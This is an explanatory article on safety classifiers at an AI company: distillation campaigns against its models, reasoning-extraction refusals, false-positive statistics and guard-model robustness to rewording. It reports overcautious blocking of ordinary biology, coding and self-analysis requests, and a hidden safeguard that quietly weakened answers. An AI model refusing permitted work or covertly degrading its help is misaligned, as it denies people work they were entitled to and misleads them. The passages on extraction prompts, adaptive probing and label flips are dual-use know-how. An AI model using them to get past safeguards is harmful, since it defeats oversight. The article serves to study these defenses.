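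In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI took a stronger position, calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They based this on the campaigns' scale and sophistication, but a company might send millions of prompts even if they helped only a little, because they are cheap. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the mismatch is a reason for caution about the details.

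Some critics think distillation does little harm, or even some good. In *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*, Rowe reports the views that a distilled model can catch up with its teacher but never overtake it, and that distillation helps competition by stopping any one laboratory from getting too far ahead. The claim about overtaking seems too strong, because a student that uses its teacher as a grader learns by trial and error as well as by imitation, and an extractor can combine the strengths of several teachers.

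Anthropic's main worry is that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so even a somewhat weaker copy could help people with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The competition argument is a fair reply to complaints about lost revenue, but it doesn't address this worry.

Anthropic also has commercial and political interests in these accusations. The accused companies are its competitors, and Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's AI progress. In its February post, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports, because extraction on this scale requires advanced chips. Those interests are a good reason to be skeptical of Anthropic's estimates of how much its rivals depend on Claude, but a weaker reason to doubt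 that large-scale extraction happens, since Google also reports it and blames companies and researchers around the world, not only in China.

The evidence on whether the newer defenses work is mixed. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with distillation classifiers, but the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic says the Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities and gave up, but it credits its cybersecurity safeguards for this, not the distillation classifiers. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

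## Why asking a model about itself can look like extraction

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time has little except wording to judge by, and people who want to copy a model often use the same words as people who want to understand one of its answers. Anthropic's documentation for the "reasoning_extraction" refusal, which stopped the expense-claims developer, gives the clearest public statement of how a model developer distinguishes the two.

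### What the rule covers

Anthropic says these refusals usually come from prompts that ask the model to put its reasoning in the answer, either word for word or in a fixed format. Its common examples are:

- a section labeled "thinking" or "reasoning", or a scratchpad, that the model fills in before it answers
- a field named "reasoning", "thinking" or "trace" in JSON (a format that programs use to exchange data) or in the input to a software tool
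- the model's private notes, or a running log of its reasoning
- reasoning that the prompt asks for verbatim or in full

Programmers have written instructions like these for years because a model often answers better if it works through the problem first, and a labeled section lets their software separate the working from the result. Newer Claude models do this working by default, in a separate part of the response, so the instructions are now mostly unnecessary as well as risky.

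Another default may lead developers to use the forbidden wording. Anthropic returned a summary of the model's reasoning by default with Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, but developers have to turn it on for newer ones. A developer who upgrades and finds the reasoning field blank can restore the summary by changing one setting. If they instead tell the model to put its reasoning in the answer, they are asking for it in the one place the rule forbids.

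The user may not have written the words that trigger the classifier. Anthropic warns that they can be in a system prompt, a tool description (which tells the model what a piece of software does) or a skill (a saved set of instructions for a particular kind of task). Suppose an accountant types "reconcile the March invoices" into a program that her firm bought, and the program's developer had added a skill that tells the model to keep a running log of its reasoning. Her request comes back empty, even though she asked nothing about the model. If she tries to work out what went wrong, she will probably look first at what she typed.

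The program could safely have logged which invoices the model compared and what it changed, because Anthropic allows a summary of the model's actions. Anthropic also allows a short explanation of an answer, the evidence behind it, and the summarized reasoning that developers can switch on. But actions and reasoning aren't always easy to tell apart. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 recommends having the model keep notes on what it learned from earlier work, including why each lesson mattered. An entry such as "I first took the duplicate invoice for an error" could belong in those notes or in a log of the model's reasoning.

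When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic's documentation defined the category in one sentence and pointed developers to the model's separate reasoning output. It gave no examples of forbidden wording and didn't say that developers could still ask for an explanation. A flag had milder consequences then, because Anthropic passed requests it flagged as distillation to Claude Opus 4.8. It now recommends no fallback for this category. The rule now also applies to Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Developers can now find out much more easily what they did wrong, but they lose the whole answer when a request is flagged by mistake.

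### Misapplied rules and broad rules

The classifier can flag a harmless request for two reasons. It may misapply its rule, for example by flagging a customer who asked for a short explanation. Or it may apply the rule correctly, but the rule covers someone who means no harm, such as the expense-claims developer.

The refusal looks the same to the user either way, but the remedies are different. If the classifier misapplies its rule, its developer can train a better classifier. That wouldn't help the expense-claims developer, because a classifier that applied the rule perfectly would refuse her every time. She needs a narrower rule, or some way to show who she is and what she is doing.

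Anthropic's check on edited conversations blocks some legitimate programs even when it applies its rule correctly. The check looks for an exact match with the earlier conversation, so it doesn't depend on a score that could be wrong. But it stops programs that add reminders to a conversation or change the model's tools partway through, because the rule forbids those changes.

The same distinction may explain why Anthropic's documentation doesn't warn that harmless work can trigger the classifier for reasoning extraction, though it gives that warning for the other four categories of refusal. The warning was also missing in June.

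The definitions are a likelier explanation than a low error rate, though Anthropic's "low volumes" of false positives would suggest that the classifier rarely makes mistakes here. Anthropic defines the cyber and biology categories by the harm a request could enable, so flagging a request with a harmless purpose is plainly an error. It defines reasoning extraction by what the user asks for, so under that definition it was correct to refuse the expense-claims developer's request, and there is nothing to warn her about. Anthropic does allow for ordinary mistakes, since it tells developers to contact support if a reworded request is still refused.

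Anthropic makes exceptions to some other safeguards. Organizations that do legitimate cybersecurity or life sciences work can apply for wider access, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The page describes no equivalent for people who need to study a model's reasoning, and no way for them to prove that they aren't building a competitor.

### Which questions overlap with extraction

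A plain question about capabilities, such as which languages the model can read, only faintly resembles an extraction attempt, in that someone planning to copy a model would also want to know what it does well. No published example of reasoning extraction includes such a question. The only evidence that classifiers flag these questions is anecdotes from users who couldn't see what caused the flag. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 also cover stored memory, files and search results, so a flag that follows a question about languages may have a different cause.

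Some questions about a model's capabilities are also requests on a restricted subject. If a user asks whether Claude can write working code to exploit a particular software flaw, the cyber classifier may flag the question, and it would probably also flag a request for the code that didn't mention Claude.

Questions about how a model was built come closer to Anthropic's rule against helping people develop competing models. The published examples are specialized, such as AI chip design and infrastructure for training a model across many machines. A student's question about how language models learn is far from either. Still, harmless machine learning work can trigger this classifier, and at Fable 5's launch users couldn't see when the safeguard had acted. After sharp criticism from AI researchers, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologized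 and said users might get more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Because the safeguard was hidden at first, we can't tell from users' early reports how often it affected ordinary questions.

A customer who asks for the reasons behind an answer wants a chain of steps leading to a conclusion, which an extractor might also want. Anthropic permits such requests and says its classifiers don't affect conversational questions like "why did you do that?" The warnings that o1 users reported in 2024 came from another company's checks, so they are weak evidence about Claude's.

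A request for the full reasoning trace is the clearest case. The published rule covers it whatever the user's purpose, and Anthropic tells developers to expect a refusal. According to Anthropic, its distillation safeguards on Fable 5 and 5.1 also respond to attempts to extract the model's summarized thinking. A developer can read that summary by changing a setting, so a classifier may refuse a developer's request for text that is already available to them.

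Requests for the system prompt resemble requests for the trace because both ask for text that the user normally doesn't see, often word for word. But Anthropic's definition of reasoning extraction concerns the model's reasoning and doesn't mention its instructions, so a classifier that flagged a request for the system prompt as reasoning extraction would be misapplying its published rule. A refusal is weak evidence of this mistake, since the model itself may refuse if the prompt's author told it to keep the text private.

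A user who has just been blocked may ask about the safeguards, such as which words caused the block. An attacker would value that information too. Anthropic says that Fable 5's classifiers detect jailbreak attempts as well as other misuse, and a long conversation about what triggers a classifier could resemble preparation for a jailbreak.

This may have happened to Gen.Y. Sakai, who runs a medical software company. In *Anthropic Was Right About One Thing*, he describes a conversation in June 2026 about AI honesty, model evaluation and the design of classifiers that detect distillation. Partway through, the app switched him from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. He says he made no requests about cybersecurity or biology, and suspects that a safety classifier reacted to his vocabulary.

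Sakai acknowledges that he couldn't see which part of the system made the decision. The switch to Opus 4.8 doesn't show which classifier was triggered, because at the time Anthropic sent requests flagged for cyber, biology or distillation to the same model. The app's stored memory could also have contributed to the flag. For example, if it contained notes about his medical projects, they might have set off the biology classifier while he was talking about something else. He was also discussing classifiers in general, which is similar to asking Fable about its own safeguards but not the same.

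His complaint from the following day is easier to explain. He had given Fable a kidney infection question from Japan's medical licensing exam, which he used to test his own diagnostic software. The app switched him to Opus 4.8, and when he selected Fable again, it switched him back to Opus on the next turn. Anthropic had said at launch that Fable would hand off most biology and chemistry requests, because it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model quickly. So the classifier probably applied its rule correctly, but the rule was too broad for his work. The second switch adds no evidence about the trigger, because Anthropic warns that the safeguards may act again while the original request remains in the conversation.

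### How a classifier can learn trigger words

Sakai guessed that the density of words such as "distillation", "weaponization" and "grader" had set off the classifier in his first conversation. He couldn't confirm this, but a classifier could plausibly learn to react that way.

Imagine that a developer trains a very simple classifier on 1,000 extraction attempts and 1,000 harmless requests. The phrase "full reasoning" appears in 600 of the attempts and in only 10 of the harmless requests, so it is 60 times as common among the attempts. If the classifier treats each phrase as a separate clue, finding this one adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to the request's logit, the score that it later converts into a probability:

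ln(600 ÷ 10) = ln 60 ≈ 4.1

Suppose a researcher asks for the full reasoning behind a failed test, and everything else about her request gives it a logit of −3, or a probability of about 5%. The phrase "full reasoning" raises the logit to 1.1, or about 75%, so a classifier with a threshold of 50% flags a request it would otherwise have allowed.

The developer could reduce the problem by changing the training examples. Suppose he takes out 50 harmless requests that lack the phrase and replaces them with 50 that contain it, from auditors, teachers and programmers. The phrase now appears in 60 harmless requests, and the ratio falls from 60 to 10. It adds only about 2.3 to the logit:

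ln(600 ÷ 60) = ln 10 ≈ 2.3

The researcher's request now scores −0.7, or about 33%, and gets through. Her wording and the threshold are the same as before, but the training set contains more requests from people like her.

With that improvement, an extraction attempt identical to her message would also get through, because no choice of training examples can separate two identical messages. The new examples help with the many requests that share a phrase but differ elsewhere, because they make the classifier rely more on the differences.

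The classifiers Anthropic has described publicly are much more sophisticated than this. Some are language models that assess the answer along with the question, and they can learn that "full reasoning" means something different next to a list of failed tests than in a bulk request for training data. But they also depend on their training examples. If nearly every example with a labeled reasoning section is an attack, the section itself becomes a useful sign of an attack, and training does little to teach the classifier anything subtler.

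Anthropic acknowledges that surface patterns can trigger its filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* lists encoded text, git commit hashes (strings of letters and digits that identify saved versions of a program) and long system prompts with intricate conditions as possible triggers. According to Anthropic, these patterns may resemble jailbreaks or attempts to disguise a request.

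Commit hashes have nothing to do with nerve gas, and programmers often paste them into conversations. The filters most likely react to them because they learned from attacks in which people encoded their requests, and a hash looks much like encoded text. Anthropic also recommends including an explanation of what such a string is for. This would make little sense if the filters reacted to the string alone, so they apparently respond to context to some extent. We can't tell from this how the reasoning-extraction classifier behaves, but it would be surprising if it didn't also react to harmless text that resembles an attack.

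The classifier may also have learned to flag more than the published rule covers. The prompts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek asked the model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. Strictly speaking, such a reconstruction is a new account rather than a copy of the internal reasoning. A classifier trained to catch those prompts could easily flag a student who gets an answer and then asks for a worked explanation, even though Anthropic permits users to ask for explanations. Anthropic doesn't say what examples it used to train the classifier, so this is plausible but unconfirmed.

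Sakai points out that people use the same vocabulary whether they want to explain a safeguard, improve it, exploit it or evade it. Drawing on his experience, he argues that changing the threshold can't solve this, because the words don't distinguish these people. He wants classifiers to consider the whole conversation and the user.

He is right about a filter that only counts words. But he assumes Fable's classifiers worked roughly like that, though Anthropic had already published a design that checks each answer in the context of the whole conversation. Considering the person is the more useful part of his proposal, since even the full conversation may not reveal what an honest-looking user will do with the answers.

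Anthropic says it now factors "account trust signals" into its safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5 as it tries to block fewer legitimate requests. It doesn't say what the signals are, but customers with years of ordinary use would presumably benefit more than new ones. Anthropic's check on edited conversations is already stricter for new accounts, where it sees the most distillation-related abuse. This is a sensible enough defense, but honest new customers don't yet have a history that would help them earn trust.

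Users also come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that certain words trigger safeguards. By his second complaint, Sakai had begun avoiding some subjects in case they set off a safeguard, without knowing which ones would. He had no way to check his guesses, and if they were wrong, he was giving up useful conversations for no benefit.

### Four ways to ask why

Suppose a homeowner asks Claude whether to repair or replace her twelve-year-old boiler. Claude recommends replacing it, and she wants to know why. The table lists four ways she could ask and compares each with what Anthropic has published.

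| Her question | What she is asking for | How it compares with the published guidance |
|---|---|---|
| "Why replace it?" | A brief reason | Allowed, as an ordinary conversational question |
| "Which of the facts I gave you mattered most?" | The evidence behind the answer | Allowed, and close to what Anthropic recommends |
| "Explain step by step how you reached that." | An account of the reasoning | Probably allowed, but the guidance is inconsistent |
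| "Write out your full chain of thought, word for word." | The full reasoning trace | Covered by the rule, so she should expect a refusal |

She may have the same purpose every time, perhaps to check whether Claude overlooked the cost of a new boiler. Someone who knows little about AI could easily choose the last wording because it sounds thorough, without realizing that it asks for something Anthropic protects.

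A request for a step-by-step explanation is the hardest to classify. Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 and 5.5 says users can still ask Claude to explain its reasoning. But its guide to Fable 5 warns that instructions to "echo, transcribe, or explain" the model's internal reasoning in its response can trigger a refusal. Anthropic's documentation on refusals says developers can ask Claude to explain its answer.

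These statements may all be accurate. The guide is about a different model and mainly covers standing instructions in prompts and skills. Explaining a recommendation to a homeowner also differs from describing the thoughts that came before it, including those that didn't contribute to it. "Explain step by step how you reached that" could mean either. The published guidance doesn't establish how a classifier would score that request, so it would be wrong to assume it gets flagged.

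Where the request appears probably matters too. If the homeowner asks once, after reading the recommendation, that is the kind of conversation Anthropic says it permits. If a developer puts the same sentence in a system prompt, the model has to explain its reasoning with every answer. That is closer to the fixed formats on Anthropic's list, and it would also produce a large, orderly collection of reasoning, whether or not the developer planned to use it.

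The homeowner loses little if she can't see the full trace. She can ask whether Claude considered the cost of a new boiler and check its answer against the figures she gave. A researcher who studies how models make decisions may want to know whether the boiler's age influenced Claude before it considered the cost, and an explanation written afterward could be sensible without answering that. The summarized reasoning might help, but a different model writes it and could leave out that detail. The researcher has a good reason to ask for the full trace, but under the published rule she would get the same refusal as someone trying to copy the model.

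## How often harmless requests are flagged

Anthropic publishes some figures on how often its classifiers flag requests, but not how many people are refused when they ask an innocent question about a model's reasoning. The published figures are easy to misread, because a classifier that rarely flags harmless requests can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags.

### Why most flags can be wrong

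Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 (1 in 10,000) are extraction attempts. Its classifier catches 95% of the attempts and flags only 0.05% of the harmless requests. It therefore flags 95 attempts and about 500 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so about 84% of its flags are wrong.

If extraction attempts are ten times as common, the same classifier looks much better:

| | 1 in 10,000 is an attempt | 1 in 1,000 is an attempt |
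|---|---|---|
| Extraction attempts | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags (95% of attempts) | 95 | 950 |
| Harmless requests | 999,900 | 999,000 |
| False flags (0.05% of harmless requests) | About 500 | About 500 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 84% | 34% |

In general, if b is the share of requests that are attempts, c is the share of attempts that the classifier catches, and f is the false positive rate, then

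share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + cb]

With the error rates above, most flags are wrong unless at least 1 request in about 1,900 is an attempt. If only 1 in 10,000 is an attempt, a developer who wants at most a tenth of flags to be wrong must cut the false positive rate from 0.05% to about 0.001%, or about one in 95,000 harmless requests.

The developer doesn't control b and can't know it exactly, since attempts the classifier misses don't show up in its records. If a rival starts a large extraction campaign, the share of flags that are wrong falls, even though the classifier is no more accurate than before and refuses just as many innocent people.

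### From one exchange to a hundred

A false positive rate of 0.05% per exchange also adds up for someone who uses the model a lot. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 100 harmless exchanges is

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9%. Over 1,000 exchanges, which a program that works through long tasks on its own might get through in a few days, it is about 39%.

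False flags often aren't independent, because a classifier reacts to subjects and wording, and the same person tends to return to the same subjects in similar words. A flagged passage may also stay in the conversation and cause another flag on the next turn.

In an extreme case, one user in a hundred works on something that the classifier flags 5% of the time, and it never flags anyone else. The average rate is still 0.05%, but over 100 exchanges that one user has a 99.4% chance of at least one false flag. So about 1% of users see false flags, and see them repeatedly, instead of the 4.9% who would see at least one if everyone were flagged at the same rate.

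### Fable 5 at launch

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct flags as well as false ones, so it isn't a false positive rate. Anthropic didn't say how long a session was. If flags were independent, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.26% of exchanges in sessions of 20 exchanges, and 0.05% in sessions of 100.

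The average was of little use to anyone who worked in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later confirmed that the launch safeguards deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. A biology student could therefore expect a fallback almost every time she asked about her subject, even though someone using the model to write a novel might never see one.

Organizations that test AI models ran into the same problem. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results:

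- Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, saw the model fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks. Most of these were science questions.
- Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.
- On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The switch to Opus 4.8 could come halfway through a task, and only a separate log recorded it.

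Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% the first way and 55.56% the second, so Opus 4.8 correctly answered nearly 38% of the questions after Fable 5's safeguards had refused them. Vals AI's overall index barely reflects these refusals, with scores of 75.14% and 74.92%.

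These tests contain far more difficult science than ordinary conversations do, so we can't use 8% or 35% to estimate what most users saw. The results also have a gap unrelated to classifiers. The ARC Prize Foundation held back its verified tests because it didn't want Anthropic to store its private questions for 30 days.

Even people who liked the model complained about its safeguards. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the release "super exciting" but the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

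*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, mentions that users couldn't ask Fable about its own system card. The card contains long passages about hacking and biological weapons, which the cyber or biology classifier could easily have flagged whichever model they described, so this isn't clear evidence of a classifier flagging self-analysis.

The review still defends Anthropic's choice. It argues that Anthropic wouldn't have released Fable without strict safeguards, so the realistic alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it all the time. The argument is good when applied to people who used the app, where Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions. It is weaker for developers who hadn't set up a fallback, because their software got no answer when a request was flagged. It also justifies launching with many false positives, but not keeping them once a better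 classifier is ready.

### What the safety margin covers

Anthropic published more detail about the safety margin when it brought Fable 5 back after the June suspension. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories and calls two of them "dual use" because the work can help both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers were meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block everything |
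| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test its defenses | Block, until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other widely available tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, or fixing a known flaw | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The safety margin overlaps heavily with the low-risk category and includes some of the benign category. According to Anthropic, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier therefore only reaches material that was probably harmless anyway, but people with a legitimate use for that material can't get it either. Since harmless requests are so much more common than attacks, they will make up nearly all of what the margin blocks.

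Anthropic uses "false positive" in two ways. Its explanation of the margin counts harmless requests blocked out of caution as false positives. But its system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", and says separately that Anthropic will keep deliberately blocking some harmless uses. If an administrator asks Fable to check her own website's encryption and the classifier blocks the request because of the margin, the block is a false positive under the first definition but arguably not under the second. A claim of "fewer false positives" is hard to interpret unless Anthropic says which definition it is using.

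### What changed between June and September

The classifier that Anthropic added on 30 June wrongly blocked programmers' requests more often, but mistaken blocks on biology requests fell in August. Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier's training examples to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* said the original setting accepted "a flood of false positives", and reported that everyday questions about symptoms and lab results would now get through far more often.

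An 85% cut is large, but we can't tell from it what share of the remaining flags are wrong. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests, of which 50 were dangerous. If the new one flags 150, including all 50 dangerous ones, two-thirds of its flags are still wrong, even though the number of false flags has fallen by almost 90%, from 950 to 100.

It's also unclear what fell by 85%. In August, Anthropic applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both could be true, but the September version would leave out legitimate questions from virologists. Fable still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model, which Anthropic says is deliberate.

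The figures for cybersecurity need similar care because Anthropic makes two different claims. It says that Fable 5.1's safeguards block 60% fewer false positives than before, and also that people who use Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Interventions can be correct, so the second figure doesn't measure only false positives.

Part of the drop came from a change in the rule. Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which the older safeguards often blocked, so a programmer who checks her own code for flaws now gets an answer. This part of the drop is not evidence that the classifier has become better at telling attackers from defenders.

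The system card for Fable 5.1 gives somewhat better evidence. Anthropic took a sample of cyber-related traffic from two older Opus models and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's did. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking.

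This test used real users' work with Claude and measured the classifiers rather than the model. Its results still depend on a language model's judgment of what counts as defensive under Anthropic's policy. If the policy treats some legitimate work as too risky, the results won't include blocks on that work.

### Benchmarks that leave the classifiers out

Researchers had been measuring needless refusals for years before Fable 5. Two early benchmarks, XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024), consist largely of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Anthropic now runs a larger test of its own, with harmless requests on sensitive subjects across 16 policy areas and seven languages. These are the results that Anthropic published in September 2026:

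| Model | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The models refuse more harmless requests on Claude.ai because the system prompt there includes safety instructions. The same instructions raised the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%. Anthropic makes the same trade-off between refusing harmless requests and handling harmful ones safely when it sets a classifier's threshold.

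Anthropic ran this test without its production classifiers, and Fable 5 almost never refused a harmless request. At launch, however, the classifiers sent users to Opus for asking what protein is, even though Fable 5 itself would have answered. This suggests that most of the needless refusals people noticed with Fable 5 came from its classifiers, so a benchmark of the model alone would have missed them.

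### The safeguard that users couldn't see

All the complaints above came from people who knew that something had blocked them. At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that didn't notify users when it acted. It covered requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the system card's original description of it. When the safeguard detected such a request, it made Fable's help less effective, for example by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal signals, rather than refusing or switching models. The user still got an answer that looked normal.

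Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If nearly all the affected traffic came from those organizations, and they used Fable about as much as everyone else, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to at least about 30% of their requests. They were probably heavier users, which would make the share lower. Even so, an affected research group could have received worse answers many times a day.

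The launch announcement didn't mention this safeguard. It listed three others, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever a request in those areas fell back to Opus. Critics found the fourth safeguard in the system card within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secrecy "appalling", Goldman reported. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage".

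In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Hacker News user frb relayed a statement from Anthropic explaining why it had hidden the safeguards. Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust enough. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which Anthropic said let it launch quickly with "very few false positives".

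An attacker who sees each refusal can keep changing his request until the refusals stop. If the only sign of a flag is a slightly worse answer, he learns much less from each attempt. A classifier that doesn't have to withstand this kind of trial and error can use a smaller safety margin, so it flags fewer harmless requests.

But a silent safeguard also gives honest users less information. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that people can't report a false positive they don't know about, and argues that such reports had helped Anthropic improve its earlier classifiers. The post adds that the safeguard could have grown to cover more work without anyone outside noticing. It also reports that the writer's friends in AI safety research couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were hesitant to use Fable even though their requests might never have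 been affected.

The secrecy also meant that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim about "very few false positives". Unless users can see when a safeguard acts, a lack of complaints isn't even weak evidence that mistakes are rare.

Anthropic reversed the decision late on 10 June, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. By 11 June, Anthropic had rewritten the passage in the system card.

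One person who commented on the LessWrong post soon got such a notice. He had asked Fable to check some possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine learning paper, and the system moved him to Opus 4.8. He wrote that the work was so good that he wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice, which the original design didn't include. The flag was probably a false positive, since correcting a published paper is very different from building a rival model.

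### What "low volumes" means for reasoning extraction

Anthropic says it charges for reasoning extraction refusals because it measures "low volumes of false positives". That statement is the only public information on how often harmless requests are flagged as reasoning extraction. Anthropic doesn't charge for a cyber refusal that arrives before any output, which suggests that false positives are more common for cyber requests.

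Refused requests are billed at the normal rate and count against the customer's usage limits. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens. If the expense-claims developer sends 10,000 claims overnight, each 2,000 tokens long, and the classifier refuses them all, she pays $200 for 10,000 empty responses. An extractor who sends millions of requests would pay far more in total, but the same price per request.

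The same statement covers biology, which hints at how Anthropic counts false positives. Fable still deliberately blocks much professional biology, and most people who ask about it are presumably not building weapons. If Anthropic counted all their blocked requests as false positives, the volume might not look low. It seems more likely to count only blocked requests that its rule doesn't cover, which would also leave out the expense-claims developer.

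Even a complete count of the innocent people flagged would not show what share of the flags are wrong. In the earlier example, the classifier made 500 false flags in a million requests, which a company might fairly call a low volume. If it also caught 95 extraction attempts, 84% of its flags were wrong, but if it caught 9,500, only 5% were.

The false-flag rate can be much higher for self-analysis requests than for other harmless requests. Suppose 2,000 of the million requests are harmless questions about the model itself, and 200 of the 500 false flags fall on them. Those questions then have a 10% chance of being refused, compared with about 0.03% for all other harmless requests. The size of this gap is invented, but we should expect some gap because self-analysis requests resemble extraction attempts more than requests for recipes or spreadsheets do.

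No published measurement has turned up, from Anthropic or anyone else, of the share of flags that are wrong or the share of harmless requests that are flagged. An outsider could estimate the second fairly easily because Anthropic labels its refusals by category. A tester could send Fable 5.1 a few hundred ordinary self-analysis requests and count the "reasoning_extraction" labels. If none of 300 varied requests produced one, the rate for requests of that kind would probably be below 1%. The share of flags that are wrong is much harder to estimate from outside, because that requires real traffic and some way of finding out what each person wanted.

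## How rewording changes a classifier's verdict

How a tester words a self-analysis request can affect the classifier's verdict. Two sentences with the same meaning may get different scores, and if the threshold lies between those scores, the verdict changes. Researchers call this a label flip.

Most of the evidence on how rewording changes verdicts comes from guard models, which are language models trained as safety classifiers. Meta, Google, IBM and others publish theirs, so researchers can download and test them as often as they like.

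### Three kinds of test

In an ordinary paraphrase test, the researcher rewords a text the way someone who wasn't trying to evade the classifier might. In a fixed test, she prepares altered wordings in advance, often difficult ones, and gives every classifier the same set. In an adaptive test, she chooses each new wording based on how the classifier responded to the previous ones.

A classifier can do well on ordinary paraphrases and fixed tests but badly on an adaptive test. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word one harmful request, and the classifier catches 990 of them. A fixed test of ten wordings picked at random estimates the classifier's average performance, but it has about a 90% chance of including none of the wordings the classifier misses (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). An attacker needs to find only one of the ten that the classifier misses, and can use each response to guide the search.

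Ordinary paraphrases are an even weaker guide, because they may not include anything like the wordings an attacker would try. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that defenses that seemed robust against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers optimized against them.

### Ordinary paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested small and large versions of three guard models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. They reworded models' answers, not users' requests. Each guard gave an answer a safety score from 0 to 1 and flagged it if the score was below 0.5.

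In one example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, and flagged only the second. The second sentence implies that the user asked for something unsafe, so the two differ slightly in meaning, but both are harmless refusals that the guard had no reason to block.

The researchers had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answer prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. The same model then paraphrased each answer and judged which paraphrases kept the meaning. If it accepted paraphrases that changed the meaning, some of the apparent label flips would be correct verdicts.

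The researchers checked this judge on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent. Counting only its most confident answers raised this share to 92%, but the judge then found fewer than 7% of the equivalent pairs.

The judge probably did better on the actual paraphrases than on the test pairs, because only about a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, while a model told to rephrase a sentence will usually keep its meaning. If 80% of the paraphrases kept it, and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 96% of the paraphrases it accepted would be genuine. Still, automatic rewording needs checking. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 967 apparent inconsistencies in more general language tasks, of which only 62% were real errors by the model.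 Faulty rewording was the most common cause of the rest.

Pinneri and Louizos also wrote some paraphrases by hand. The large Llama Guard gave the refusal "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average score of 0.98. But after at least one user prompt, it scored this sentence 0.99 lower than a more formal refusal. Faulty automatic paraphrases therefore can't explain all the instability.

The researchers grouped the original answers by score and counted an answer as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases got the opposite verdict.

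| Guard model | Flipped, original score 0.25 or below (unsafe) | Flipped, original score between 0.25 and 0.75 | Flipped, original score 0.75 or above (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
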